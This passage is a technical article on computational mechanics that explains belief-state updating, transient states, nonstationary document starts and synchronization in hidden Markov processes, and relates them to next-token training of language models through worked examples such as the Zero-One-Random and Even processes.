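# Document starts and restarts in computational mechanics: initial beliefs, transient states and synchronization in language-model training data

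## Hidden sources, belief updating and next-token training

Computational mechanics is a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaos and fluid turbulence in the 1980s. Its central construction is a machine that keeps all the information in a sequence's past that helps predict its future, and nothing else. Researchers have recently applied the theory to language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text one piece at a time. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from artificial sources of known design. They could use a linear map to recover, from a network's internal activity, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the source's hidden states.

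The founding definitions of computational mechanics assume sequences with an infinite past and statistics that are the same at every moment. Text for training a language model has neither property, because it comes as documents that each have a first word, and when one ends another starts, often on an unrelated subject. This raises the question of whether the belief-updating account of prediction can accommodate restarts. In the online post that preceded their paper of the same title, Shai and his collaborators list their focus on "ergodic and stationary processes" as a limitation and add that the theory can relax both assumptions. In a footnote to the paper, they write that if the hidden source may be as large as one likes and may start in any way, the set-up puts no limit on how sophisticated the training data can be. That claim covers what such a source can generate, but not how the start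 of a document affects the predictor.

### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A process is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed alphabet. A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates a process using a finite number of hidden states. At each step, it emits a token and moves to another state or stays in the same one. One matrix T(x) for each token x describes the HMM completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the HMM, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Adding the matrices for all tokens gives T, the matrix of transition probabilities between states. Many different HMMs can generate the same process.

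The generator also needs somewhere to start. Write η0 for the initial distribution over hidden states, as a row of numbers that add up to 1. For a word w, meaning any finite string of tokens, let T(w) be the product of the matrices for its tokens in order. The probability that the sequence begins with w is then

Pr(w) = η0 T(w) **1**

where **1** is a column of ones. The matrix product adds up the probabilities of all hidden paths that could have produced w, and the column of ones adds over the states in which those paths end.

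An observer sees the tokens and never the states. If the observer knows the matrices, the best available summary of the tokens so far is a belief state η, a probability distribution over the hidden states. (Computational mechanics also calls it a mixed state.) When token x arrives, the new belief is

η' = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

This is Bayes's rule. For each hidden state, the numerator gives the joint probability of seeing x and landing in that state. The denominator is the total probability of x, which is also the probability the observer should have forecast for x beforehand, so the same calculation gives both the forecast and the updated belief. The formula requires an initial belief, but it doesn't require an infinite past or statistics that are the same at every position. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025), a paper on mixtures of sources, defines the belief after a word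 as the best guess of an observer who knows the word, the machine and the initial distribution.

### The Zero-One-Random process

Shai and colleagues use an example small enough to follow by hand, the Zero-One-Random (Z1R) process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are named after what comes next.

| Current state | Token emitted | Next state | Probability |
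|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | S1 | 1 |
| S1 | 1 | SR | 1 |
| SR | 0 | S0 | 1/2 |
| SR | 1 | S0 | 1/2 |

Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle, with belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over (S0, S1, SR), and sees a 1. State S0 cannot emit a 1. State S1 always emits a 1 and moves to SR, which puts 1/3 on SR. State SR emits a 1 half the time and moves to S0, which puts 1/6 on S0. The numerator is therefore (1/6, 0, 1/3). Its entries sum to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1, and dividing by that sum gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next symbol is also a 1, the generator must now be in S0, because it can emit two 1s in a row only by passing from S1 through SR. If the next symbol is a 0, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

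Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, give a procedure for finding the beliefs that all possible words lead to. It starts from the initial belief, computes the probability of each token and the belief that token leads to, merges duplicates, and repeats until no new beliefs appear. The result is the mixed-state presentation, a state machine whose states are the reachable beliefs and whose transitions are belief updates. For Z1R it has seven states. In three of them the observer is certain that the hidden state is S0, S1 or SR, and once the belief reaches one of these three, it moves only among them. The other four are the starting belief and the beliefs after 0, after 1 and after 10, and the observer never returns to any of them after leaving it. Z1R is an unusually simple case. When a hidden state and a token together do not determine the next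 hidden state, the procedure typically never ends, even for a generator with two or three states.

Jurgens and Crutchfield always start from the stationary distribution, which a step of T leaves unchanged. For Z1R, this is the uniform belief. Other starting beliefs are possible and lead to different machines.

### Stationary, ergodic, transient

A process is stationary if every word has the same probability at every position. Z1R observed from an unknown point in its cycle is stationary, and every position holds a 1 with probability 1/2. A process is ergodic if one long enough sample shows all of its statistics. Repeated tosses of a single biased coin are ergodic because a long enough run of tosses reveals the bias. Writers often mention the two properties together. Jurgens and Crutchfield, for example, restrict themselves to "stationary, ergodic processes" and then state a formula that expresses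 only stationarity.

Restarts make it necessary to keep three conditions apart.

A nonstationary start is a property of the source. If Z1R always starts in state S0, the first token is always 0, the second is always 1, and the third is 0 or 1 with equal probability. These differences between positions never fade because the cycle has a fixed length. An observer who knows that Z1R starts in S0 always knows its current state.

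Nonergodicity is also a property of the source, and a stationary source can have it. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%. Someone picks one of them at random and tosses it forever. The process is stationary, and each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads if we don't know which coin was picked. But the fraction of heads in a single run almost surely approaches 90% or 10%, not 50%.

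A transient phase of belief is a property of the observer. Z1R seen from an unknown point is stationary and ergodic, but the observer's belief still passes through states to which it never returns. The physicist Peter Grassberger, a critic of the field, makes the same point in *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2025), where he argues that the process of observing is in general not stationary, even if the source is.

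The opening of a real document can involve all three. Documents tend to open in characteristic ways, such as with titles or greetings. They also come from many writers on many subjects, and a reader at the first word does not yet know which writer or subject this one has. Anyone who argues that restarts violate "stationarity" has to specify which of the three they mean, because the remedies differ.

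### Causal states and the ε-machine

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) gave the theory its standard mathematical form. It covers only stationary processes whose position index runs over all the integers, including negative ones. Two infinite pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. The ε-machine consists of the map from pasts to causal states and the probabilities of moving from one causal state to another while emitting each token.

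From these definitions they prove that the current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state, a property later called unifilarity. They also prove that causal states predict the future as well as the complete past does, and that no other set of states does so with less memory. They measure memory by the entropy of the distribution over states, which they call statistical complexity.

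For Z1R, an infinite past reveals the point in the cycle with probability 1, so there are three causal states, which match S0, S1 and SR. This excludes the four transient beliefs, including (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which an observer holds before seeing any symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that transient causal states also exist, and that they describe how a lengthening history narrows down the recurrent ones, but leave them aside because their definitions take the infinite limit.

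The grouping also works on finite histories. A predictive state is a class of finite histories, including the empty one, that give the same distribution over all futures. Z1R has seven predictive states, one for each belief in its mixed-state presentation. In an HMM with redundant states, several beliefs can share one predictive state, since they may differ only in hidden distinctions that never affect a token. Only the finite version applies to a document, because each word has a limited number of words before it. The third word, for example, has two.

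### What training on text adds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over a large set of documents. If an HMM generated the text, the predictor with the lowest average loss would give each possible next token x probability η T(x) **1**, the denominator of the belief update.

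Even this ideal predictor has an average loss of h(ℓ) at position ℓ, where h(ℓ) is the average uncertainty about token ℓ given all the earlier tokens. For Z1R started at an unknown point, h(1) is one bit, and h(ℓ) falls towards a third of a bit because only one token in three is random.

Low loss does not by itself prove that a network tracks beliefs, because the loss depends only on forecasts and distinct beliefs can give the same forecast for the next token. In Z1R, for example, the starting belief, the belief after 01 and the belief after 10 all give even odds. Their forecasts differ for later tokens, so a predictor that merged these beliefs would have higher loss on those tokens. This is a reason to expect a well-trained network to represent the distinctions, but whether it does has to be tested.

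A model can read only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its context window, and documents vary in length. Engineers therefore often pack several documents, or pieces of documents, into one training window. They may also insert a boundary token, written # here, to mark where a new document starts. We can treat the training windows as cut from a document stream, an endless sequence of documents laid end to end. A window can start in the middle of a document. It can also run across a join between two documents, where the predictor sees the restart if # marks it and otherwise has to infer it. The tokens before a join are useless for predicting what follows only if the new document is independent of the old one.

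### Origins, and a quarrel about them

The idea of treating an observer's belief as a process goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, who used it in the 1950s to study the entropy of HMMs. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) restates his result in modern notation. The distribution over hidden states given the infinite past of observations is a stationary Markov process, and averaging the uncertainty of the next symbol over the long-run distribution of this process gives the entropy rate. The process is stationary because it conditions on an infinite past, unlike the beliefs of someone opening a document, which are not stationary. *The Capacity of Finite-State Channels in the High-Noise Regime* (2010) notes that the long-run distribution is now called the Blackwell measure.

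Upper's doctoral thesis in mathematics at Berkeley, *Theory and Algorithms for Hidden Markov Models and Generalized Hidden Markov Models* (1997), worked out when two such models represent the same process and how to find the smallest equivalent one. James Crutchfield's group made belief states a routine tool. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) uses them to connect a process's forward ε-machine with its time-reversed one, and *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) treats them as a record of how an observer synchronizes to a source. According to Crutchfield's *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), the group came to mixed states, its term for belief states, through the transient causal states that appeared once the group allowed finite pasts.

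Grassberger disputes the group's claims to originality. In *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017), he argues that ε-machines, causal states and statistical complexity had all appeared under other names in his 1986 paper, and that he had explained statistical complexity to Crutchfield in detail at a workshop in 1987. Crutchfield replied that the priority claims are unsubstantiated and rest on "false memories". Grassberger answered in 2018 that Crutchfield's first paper on the subject, written with Karl Young, had cited the 1986 paper. In his 2025 paper, Grassberger adds that the mixed-state method is just the forward algorithm, the standard procedure for computing probabilities in an HMM.

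The algebra supports that last point, since his update equation differs from Jurgens and Crutchfield's only in whether the belief is written as a column or a row. But he also says they introduced mixed states, whereas they credit Blackwell and present a practical way to compute the entropy rate as their own contribution. An outsider cannot determine who told whom what in 1987.

Grassberger's technical complaint matters more for documents. He argues that forecasting always begins at some finite time, so the states of a forecasting machine must stand for finite histories and the machine must include a start node. He calls the use of infinite pasts "a fundamental misunderstanding". The distinction affects how many mixed states there are. Jurgens and Crutchfield say that the set of mixed states is typically uncountable, yet they define it as the beliefs that finite words can reach from one starting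 belief, and there are only countably many finite words. Grassberger is right that the uncountable set is the closure, which includes the limits that no finite word reaches.

He is less convincing when he says that the classification of infinite pasts fails altogether for some sources. His example uses a fair coin with sides A and B. Each overlapping pair of tosses becomes one token, 0 for BA and 1 for anything else. After the word 01, the last toss is equally likely to have been A or B, as it was before any token, so the start node recurs. But infinite pasts of this source can still be classified by the number of 1s since the latest 0. The classes overlap only if one lets the start node stand for all pasts at once.

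Crutchfield replies that the theory has always contained a family of definitions, with finite or infinite pasts, each suited to a different question. The family includes a start state, which he defines as the state of the process for an observer who has a correct model and has made no measurements.

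## The belief held before the first token

An observer who knows the source holds a belief even before seeing a token. For an HMM this is the initial belief η0, which together with the tokens determines every later belief. Observers who use the same matrices T(x) but start from different beliefs can end up with machines of different sizes, and their uncertainty can change quite differently over the course of a document.

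### Building the machine one belief at a time

With the uniform start for Z1R, a first token of 1 leads to the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3) over (S0, S1, SR), as before, and a 0 leads to (1/3, 2/3, 0). Both beliefs are new, so we add both to the list.

After a first 0, the process is in either S0, which would emit another 0, or S1, which would emit a 1. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 1/3, which leaves the observer certain of S1, or 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves the observer certain of SR. The belief after a first 1 leads either to certainty of S0 or to an even split between S0 and S1. Expanding that split and the three certainties produces no new beliefs, so the construction stops at seven.

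| Belief | Weights on (S0, S1, SR) | Probability of 0 | After a 0 | After a 1 | Uncertainty about next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | Seen 0 | Seen 1 | 1 bit |
| Seen 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | Sure of S1 | Sure of SR | 0.918 bits |
| Seen 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | Seen 10 | Sure of S0 | 0.918 bits |
| Seen 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | Sure of S1 | Sure of SR | 1 bit |
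| Sure of S0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Sure of S1 | impossible | 0 bits |
| Sure of S1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | impossible | Sure of SR | 0 bits |
| Sure of SR | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | Sure of S0 | Sure of S0 | 1 bit |

The first four beliefs are transient and the three certainties are recurrent. A Z1R observer passes through each transient belief at most once, but observers of other processes can return to one. The Even Process, another standard example, has two hidden states, A and B. In A it emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In B it always emits a 1 and returns to A, so 1s come in blocks of even length. The stationary belief is (2/3, 1/3). After a 1 it becomes (1/2, 1/2), and after 11 it is back at (2/3, 1/3). An observer can alternate between these two beliefs many times before the first 0 shows that the process is in A. The starting belief is still transient, because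 a 0 eventually comes with probability 1 and the observer never returns to that belief afterward.

The finished machine also yields h(ℓ), the average uncertainty at each position. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, use it to explain why language models predict better as they read more of a text. Let W be the matrix of transition probabilities between beliefs, let u be the column of next-token uncertainties (the last column of the table), and let δ be a row with a 1 at the initial belief and 0 elsewhere. Then

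h(ℓ) = δ W^(ℓ−1) u

The powers of W give the probability of each belief at each position, and h(ℓ) is the average of the uncertainties in u, weighted by those probabilities. In Z1R, the start belief has probability 1 at position 1, so h(1) is 1 bit. At position 2 the probability is split between "Seen 0" and "Seen 1", which gives 0.918 bits. At position 3, "Sure of S0" and "Sure of S1" each have probability 1/6, while "Sure of SR" and "Seen 10" each have 1/3. Only the last two contribute, at 1 bit each, so h(3) is 0.667 bits. From position 4 onwards, the three "Sure of" beliefs each have probability 1/3, and h(ℓ) stays at 0.333 bits. The transient beliefs therefore have zero probability after three tokens. In other sources their probability falls more slowly, and in some it never reaches zero.

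### Which initial belief is the right one

This construction does not depend on starting from a uniform belief. Shai and colleagues write the belief after a sequence of tokens in terms of an unspecified initial belief, then add that the stationary distribution is the optimal choice "for stationary processes". This condition is easy to overlook because most worked examples in the literature use stationary processes.

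In *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, Riechers and Crutchfield include the initial distribution in the definition of an HMM, alongside the matrices, and then set it to the stationary distribution. They write that another choice "is useful in many contexts, but yields a nonstationary process", and they avoid it "for simplicity". This remark assumes that every hidden state can eventually lead to every other. In the example of two coins, someone picks one coin and tosses it forever, so the source never moves between its two hidden states. T is then the identity matrix, and every initial distribution is stationary. The observer therefore can't use stationarity to choose an initial belief and has to know how often each coin gets picked.

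For a collection of documents, the right η0 is the distribution of the hidden state at the first token of a document. In a blog post for their research group Simplex, Ray, Riechers and Shai treat a text's language, genre and speaker as properties that the source sets once, at the beginning, and that shape everything after. The state at a text's first word need not have the same distribution as the state at a random word in the middle.

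Suppose every document begins in S0, so that it runs 0, 1, random bit, and so on, but the predictor starts from the uniform belief. It assigns probability 1/2 to the first 0, for a loss of 1 bit, and 2/3 to the 1 that follows, for a loss of 0.585 bits. These two tokens determine the phase, so its later predictions are ideal. A predictor that started with the correct belief would have zero loss on both tokens, so the wrong belief adds a total loss of 1.585 bits, or log2(3).

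The same calculation gives a general bound. Suppose a document w starts in hidden state i, and the predictor's initial belief gives that state weight η0(i) > 0. The predictor assigns w the probability η0 T(w) **1**, which is a sum over starting states, and the term for state i is η0(i) times the true probability of w. The sum is at least as large as this term, so the predictor's total extra loss is at most log2(1/η0(i)) bits, however long the document is.

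If the weight is zero, there is no such protection, and the stationary distribution can easily put zero weight on the opening of a text. For example, a set of documents might all open with the same four-token licence notice and continue as free prose. An HMM for them has four header states, each of which emits its fixed token and moves on, and a set of prose states that never lead back to the header. The source stays in the prose states once it reaches them, so the stationary distribution gives the header states no weight. If the first token of the notice never occurs in prose, an observer who starts from the stationary belief gives it probability zero, and the update divides zero by zero. The stationary belief is therefore unusable at the first token, although it would work well for an observer who starts in the middle of the document.

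Riechers and Crutchfield distinguish an average over several starting beliefs from a single belief that is itself an average. The distinction matters when a reader has information before the text begins. Suppose two observers watch stationary Z1R, whose three phases are equally likely. One is told the current phase before the first token, and the other is told nothing. The informed observer starts out certain of the phase, and its uncertainty about the next token averages 1/3 of a bit from the first position on. The uninformed observer starts from the uniform belief, with a full bit of uncertainty. The token statistics are the same in both cases. A title or web address that comes with a document also gives a reader information before the first token.

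### The same source, started at a known phase

Now let every document begin in S0 and let the observer know it. The initial belief is (1, 0, 0), and from there the observer follows the source round its cycle without ever being in doubt about the state. The machine has three beliefs, all recurrent, and no transient ones. With unchanged matrices, the average uncertainty looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
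|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(ℓ), stationary start | 1 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| h(ℓ), start in S0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Over six tokens, the total loss is 3.585 bits with the stationary start and 2 bits with the known start. The difference is again log2(3) bits, the information needed to identify the phase.

Riechers and colleagues base part of their argument on the fact that average uncertainty cannot rise with position in a stationary process. In the lower row, however, it rises from 0 to 1 bit at position 3 and again every three tokens after that. The difference comes from one step of the proof.

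### Why average uncertainty cannot rise in a stationary process

Write X(1), X(2) and so on for the tokens, and H(Y | Z) for the average uncertainty about Y given Z. Then for any ℓ

h(ℓ+1) = H( X(ℓ+1) | X(1), X(2), …, X(ℓ) )

≤ H( X(ℓ+1) | X(2), …, X(ℓ) )

= H( X(ℓ) | X(1), …, X(ℓ−1) ) = h(ℓ)

The inequality holds for every process because hiding the first token from the observer cannot, on average, make a forecast more certain. The equality in the last line requires stationarity. It replaces the block of tokens from 2 to ℓ+1 with the block from 1 to ℓ, and the two blocks have the same distribution only if word probabilities do not depend on position.

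For Z1R started in S0, with ℓ = 2, the uncertainty about token 3 given tokens 1 and 2 is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit given token 2 alone, so the inequality holds. But the uncertainty about token 2 given token 1 is 0, because token 2 is always a 1. The equality therefore fails by 1 bit, and h(3) exceeds h(2) by the same amount. In general, the rise from one position to the next can be no larger than the gap between the two sides of the equality, so a source that is close to stationary can show only small rises.

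Text with a fixed opening behaves in the same way. In documents that begin with the four-token licence notice, h(ℓ) is zero for four positions and then jumps to the entropy of the first word of the prose. It may well fall again after that, as the reader picks up the subject and style. An ideal predictor's loss would follow the same curve, so a sharp rise in a trained model's loss at the fifth token does not by itself indicate a fault in the model.

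Whether the irregularity fades depends on the source. If the Even Process always starts in A, h(ℓ) is 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. The values alternate above and below 2/3, and the gap halves each time, so the effect of the start is undetectable after a few dozen tokens. Z1R has a rigid cycle, so the irregularity never fades. Prose after a header is presumably closer to the Even Process, but in a form with numbered fields the irregularity might last until the form ends.

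If a process is stationary, a well-trained model's uncertainty about the next token cannot rise on average as it sees more context, but it need not fall. Riechers and colleagues write that it "must go down as it sees more context" if the process is approximately stationary, but in their own example of a biased coin it stays level from the first toss. The average is over all documents, so a reader of one particular text may become less sure at any point. In a single stationary Z1R sequence that begins 1, 0, for example, the observer's uncertainty about the next token goes from 1 bit to 0.918 and then back up to 1.

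### A document has no infinite past

Causal states were originally defined as classes of infinite pasts, but no document has an infinite past. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) still uses this definition. Its overview of the theory begins with a process indexed by all the integers and groups the histories of a stationary system into causal states. Shalizi's online notebook entry *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* also compares histories that extend infinitely far back.

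In *Equivalence of History and Generator ϵ-Machines*, Travers and Crutchfield (2025) define when two infinite pasts are equivalent. A single infinite past normally has probability zero, so conditional probabilities given that past can't be computed by dividing one probability by another. Instead, they compute the probability of each future word given the last t tokens of the past, and let t grow. With probability 1, these probabilities converge. Two pasts are equivalent if the limits are the same for every future word.

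The infinite definition therefore rests on finite pasts, but ones that can always be extended further back. At the fifth token of a document, however, t cannot exceed 4. The method also assumes stationarity from the start, since it assigns each word a single probability regardless of position. The paper leaves the empty word out of its set of words, which is harmless for its purpose, but the empty word is exactly the history a reader has at the start of a document.

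Predictive states solve this problem by grouping finite histories instead. Riechers and colleagues give this as their first definition. Each history starts at the first token, and histories of different lengths can share a state. The definition requires only a distribution over sequences that have a beginning.

In the stationary Even Process, the predictive state of the empty history also contains 11, 1111 and every longer even run of 1s, because the probabilities of all future sequences after any of these are the same as at the start. When Z1R starts in S0, the empty history shares its predictive state with all histories whose length is a multiple of three. Z1R then has three predictive states, compared with seven for the stationary start.

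Causal states are useful because the current state and the next token determine the next state. Predictive states have the same property, and proving it doesn't require stationarity. Suppose w and w′ are in the same predictive state and token x arrives. The probability of a future v after wx is the probability of xv after w, divided by the probability of x after w. Both quantities are the same for w′, so wx and w′x are also in the same predictive state. An observer who remembers only the predictive state can therefore predict the future as well as one who remembers the full history.

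Starting from a machine instead of a past might avoid the problem. In his reply to Grassberger, Crutchfield says that one can either derive an ε-machine from a process or specify an ε-machine and let it generate a process. He adds that the theory of generators "is not at issue" in the dispute. Travers and Crutchfield prove that the two routes give the same ε-machine under certain conditions.

Their generator ε-machine is an HMM in which every state can be reached from every other, the current state and token determine the next state, and any two states differ in the probability of some future word. They generate a process from it by drawing the first state from the stationary distribution. They prove that the finite machines of this kind correspond one to one to the finite machines obtained by grouping infinite pasts.

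The preprint version, *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011), gives the full argument. As an observer sees longer blocks of tokens from the generator, the probability of still being quite unsure of the current state falls exponentially. This is fast enough that, with probability 1, the observer's best guess is right for all blocks beyond some length. Almost every infinite past therefore determines one generator state, and pasts that determine the same state give the same probabilities for future tokens.

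An example in the preprint shows where documents fall outside the theorem. The Alternating Biased Coins process tosses two coins in turn, and a fair draw decides which goes first. An observer who has seen an infinite past can tell which coin is next, because the frequency of heads on every other toss approaches one coin's bias or the other's. The process therefore has two causal states, the same number as its generator. If the same coin always goes first, the two-state machine still generates the sequences, and an observer who knows the start can still use it to predict them as well as possible. But the process is no longer stationary, so the theorem does not cover it.

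The theorem also excludes transient states, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other, and an observer eventually leaves a transient state and cannot return. In the seven-belief machine for Z1R, only the core of three certainties is a generator ε-machine. The HMM with a licence notice fails the same requirement because of its four header states. Travers and Crutchfield also exclude sources with infinitely many causal states. They assume ergodicity in the definition by infinite pasts so that it matches the generator definition, but remark that "Only stationarity is actually needed." Requiring only stationarity allows a mixture of many stationary sources but still excludes a special first token.

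One can still use a finite machine on documents by specifying the matrices and η0, then building the beliefs or the predictive states from them. However, the result is not guaranteed to agree with a classification of infinite pasts. An isolated document has no infinite pasts to classify, though a document stream can, since it can extend indefinitely in both directions.

### Two measures that assume a steady source

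In a stationary process h(ℓ) never rises and cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. The limit is the entropy rate, written h without a position. The excess entropy E is the sum of everything above that limit:

E = [h(1) − h] + [h(2) − h] + [h(3) − h] + …

The excess entropy is the total extra loss that even an ideal predictor incurs by starting without context. It is a sum over token positions, where each term is the ideal predictor's expected loss at that position minus the entropy rate h. Riechers and colleagues express the lowest possible total loss on the first L tokens as L times h, plus the first L terms of this sum. For Z1R with the stationary start, the terms are 0.667, 0.585 and 0.333 bits, and then zero. They add up to 1.585 bits, the information needed to identify one of three equally likely phases.

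For stationary processes E has a second meaning. It equals the mutual information between the infinite past and the infinite future, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The finite version shows why. Compare two readers of a long text. One has read from the first token, and the other opens the text at token L+1. At the k-th token after that point, the reader with the full past has uncertainty h(L+k). In a stationary process the latecomer has uncertainty h(k), the same as anyone at the k-th token of a text. The information that the first L tokens carry about the next K is the total gap between the two readers:

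[h(1) − h(L+1)] + [h(2) − h(L+2)] + … + [h(K) − h(L+K)]

When K is large, most of these terms cancel, leaving h(1) + … + h(L) minus L terms from far along the sequence, each close to h. This is the sum of the first L terms of E. The argument assumes that a reader who starts at token L+1 is in the same situation as one who starts at token 1, which is false when every document begins with a licence notice.

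The two meanings disagree for Z1R started in S0. In this case h(ℓ) has no limit, although the average loss per token still tends to 1/3 of a bit. If one uses that average as h, the running sum is −1/3 after one token, −2/3 after two, 0 after three, and then repeats. The running sum therefore cannot be a mutual information, which is never negative. The mutual information between the first L tokens and the rest is zero for every L, because the phase is known from the start and the random bits are independent.

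For the Even Process started in A, the sum converges to 0.222 bits, but the information that a long opening stretch shares with the rest of the sequence approaches 0.918 bits. Both quantities are well defined and may be useful. Anyone who computes one from a loss curve on real documents and reports it as the other will be wrong.

The second measure is statistical complexity (Cμ), the entropy of the distribution over causal states. *The Past and the Future in the Present* (2010) treats a process as a channel from past to future, where E is the information the channel transmits and Cμ is the channel's sophistication. E is never greater than Cμ. In Z1R with the stationary start, both are 1.585 bits.

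E and Cμ differ in the Golden Mean Process, which never emits two 1s in a row and, in its simplest version, emits 0 or 1 with equal probability after every 0. The predictor has to remember whether the last token was a 1, which takes 0.918 bits on average (Cμ), but the past and future share only 0.252 bits (E). *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* calls the difference crypticity. The least memory needed to generate the process lies between E and Cμ.

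Cμ is a single number because the distribution over causal states is the same at every moment of a stationary process with an infinite past. For an observer who begins at a first token, the corresponding quantity is the entropy of the distribution over predictive states at each position. In Z1R with the stationary start, it is 0 bits before the first token, 1 bit before the second, 1.918 bits before the third, and 1.585 bits before the fourth and every later token. The memory required peaks before the third token, when the observer may or may not know the causal state yet, and then drops to Cμ.

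When Z1R starts in S0, the entropy is 0 at every position because the position determines the state. A predictor without a separate counter still has to track three states, and the entropy pooled over all positions is again 1.585 bits. The memory requirement therefore depends on whether the predictor is given its position.

Riechers and colleagues derive the lowest loss at a given position for any distribution over training sequences of a fixed length, without assuming stationarity. They add that assumption only afterwards, to show that the lowest loss declines with position.

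| Result | Does it survive a nonstationary start? | What happens at the start of a document |
|---|---|---|
| Belief updating | Yes | It works from any η0 that gives the observed tokens positive probability |
| Mixed-state presentation | Yes | Its states depend on η0: seven or three for Z1R |
| Predictive states over finite histories | Yes | The empty history has a state of its own or shares one with later histories |
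| h(ℓ) as the lowest average loss at position ℓ | Yes | It can rise, fall or cycle |
| h(ℓ+1) ≤ h(ℓ) | Only stationarity guarantees it | Z1R from S0 gives 0, 0, 1, repeating |
| Entropy rate as the limit of h(ℓ) | Only stationarity guarantees it | The limit exists for the Even Process from A, but not for Z1R from S0 |
| Excess entropy as past–future mutual information | Only stationarity guarantees it | The Even Process from A gives 0.222 bits for the sum and 0.918 for the information |
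| Causal states as classes of infinite pasts | No | A single document has no infinite past |
| Statistical complexity as one number | No | The entropy over predictive states can change with position |

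## Synchronization: how an observer comes to know the state

An observer who starts with a uniform belief over Z1R's states knows its state after at most three tokens. Computational mechanics calls this synchronization. The word can refer to three different things, but the difference isn't visible in Z1R because all three happen at the same time.

An observer may learn the generator's hidden state, putting all its belief on one state. It may also learn the causal state, which means forecasting the whole future as well as someone who has read the infinite past. An observer may also forget a wrong initial belief. Two readers who start with different beliefs and see the same tokens can come to agree even if neither ever learns the state. A predictor that starts a document with the wrong belief only needs to forget it to predict well from then on.

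### A hidden state that nobody can learn

Mess3, a standard example, has three hidden states (1, 2 and 3) and three tokens (A, B and C). At each step the generator stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a token, which matches the state it is now in (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.85. The other two tokens each have probability 0.075. Other versions of Mess3 use different probabilities.

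| Tokens seen | Belief over (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| None | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| A | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) |
| AA | (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) |
| AB | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) |
| A very long run of As | (0.989, 0.005, 0.005) |

For an observer who starts from the uniform belief, uncertainty about the hidden state never falls below the 0.08 bits in the last row, because the state may have changed at the latest step and the latest token may be misleading. The belief after any word can still be computed exactly, and no observer who sees only the tokens can make better forecasts than those based on it.

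The possible beliefs form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The three tokens produce three copies, each containing three smaller ones, and so on. The reachable beliefs therefore accumulate on a fractal. Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal inside trained transformers.

*Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) divides the uncertainty about the hidden state that remains after an infinite past into two parts. Gauge information is the part that would remain even if the observer also knew the entire future. For example, if we describe a fair coin with two identical hidden states and never switch between them, no sequence of tosses can reveal which state we chose. Oracular information is what the hidden state reveals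 about the future beyond what the past reveals. Mess3 has both kinds, and because of its oracular information, an observer told the true state could forecast better than one who had seen only the past tokens.

The causal states of Mess3 are the beliefs that infinite pasts lead to, not its three hidden states. These beliefs are points on the fractal. A reader of a finite document can get ever closer to the right point without becoming certain which hidden state the process is in.

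### Synchronizing words

In an ε-machine the hidden states are the causal states, so learning the current hidden state also means learning the current causal state. In *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, Travers and Crutchfield (2010) studied how quickly an observer who knows a finite ε-machine learns its current state. They assumed the same conditions on the machine as in their work on equivalent definitions, including a stationary start.

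A synchronizing word leaves the observer certain of the current state. In Z1R the shortest ones are 00, 01, 11, 100 and 101. The observer then stays certain, because the state and each new token determine the next state. A synchronizing word works whatever came before it, so if a machine has even one, the observer eventually synchronizes on almost every sequence, because the word eventually appears. Travers and Crutchfield call a machine with a synchronizing word exact. A boundary token that always led to the same state would be a synchronizing word of length one.

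The probability that the observer is still unsynchronized falls at least exponentially with the number of tokens seen. From each state, we can choose a path that ends by emitting the synchronizing word. Let n be the length of the longest of these paths and p the probability of the least likely one. Whatever has happened so far, the word will appear within the next n tokens with probability at least p. After m stretches of n tokens, the probability that the observer is still unsynchronized is therefore at most (1 − p)^m. This bound holds for every starting state, so it also applies when the process does not start in its stationary distribution.

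Travers and Crutchfield also give a test for exactness that compares the states two at a time. A pair passes if one state can emit a word that the other cannot, or if some word leads from both states to the same state. The machine is exact if every pair passes, and one can then build a synchronizing word by joining words that each eliminate at least one remaining candidate state.

### The Even Process, token by token

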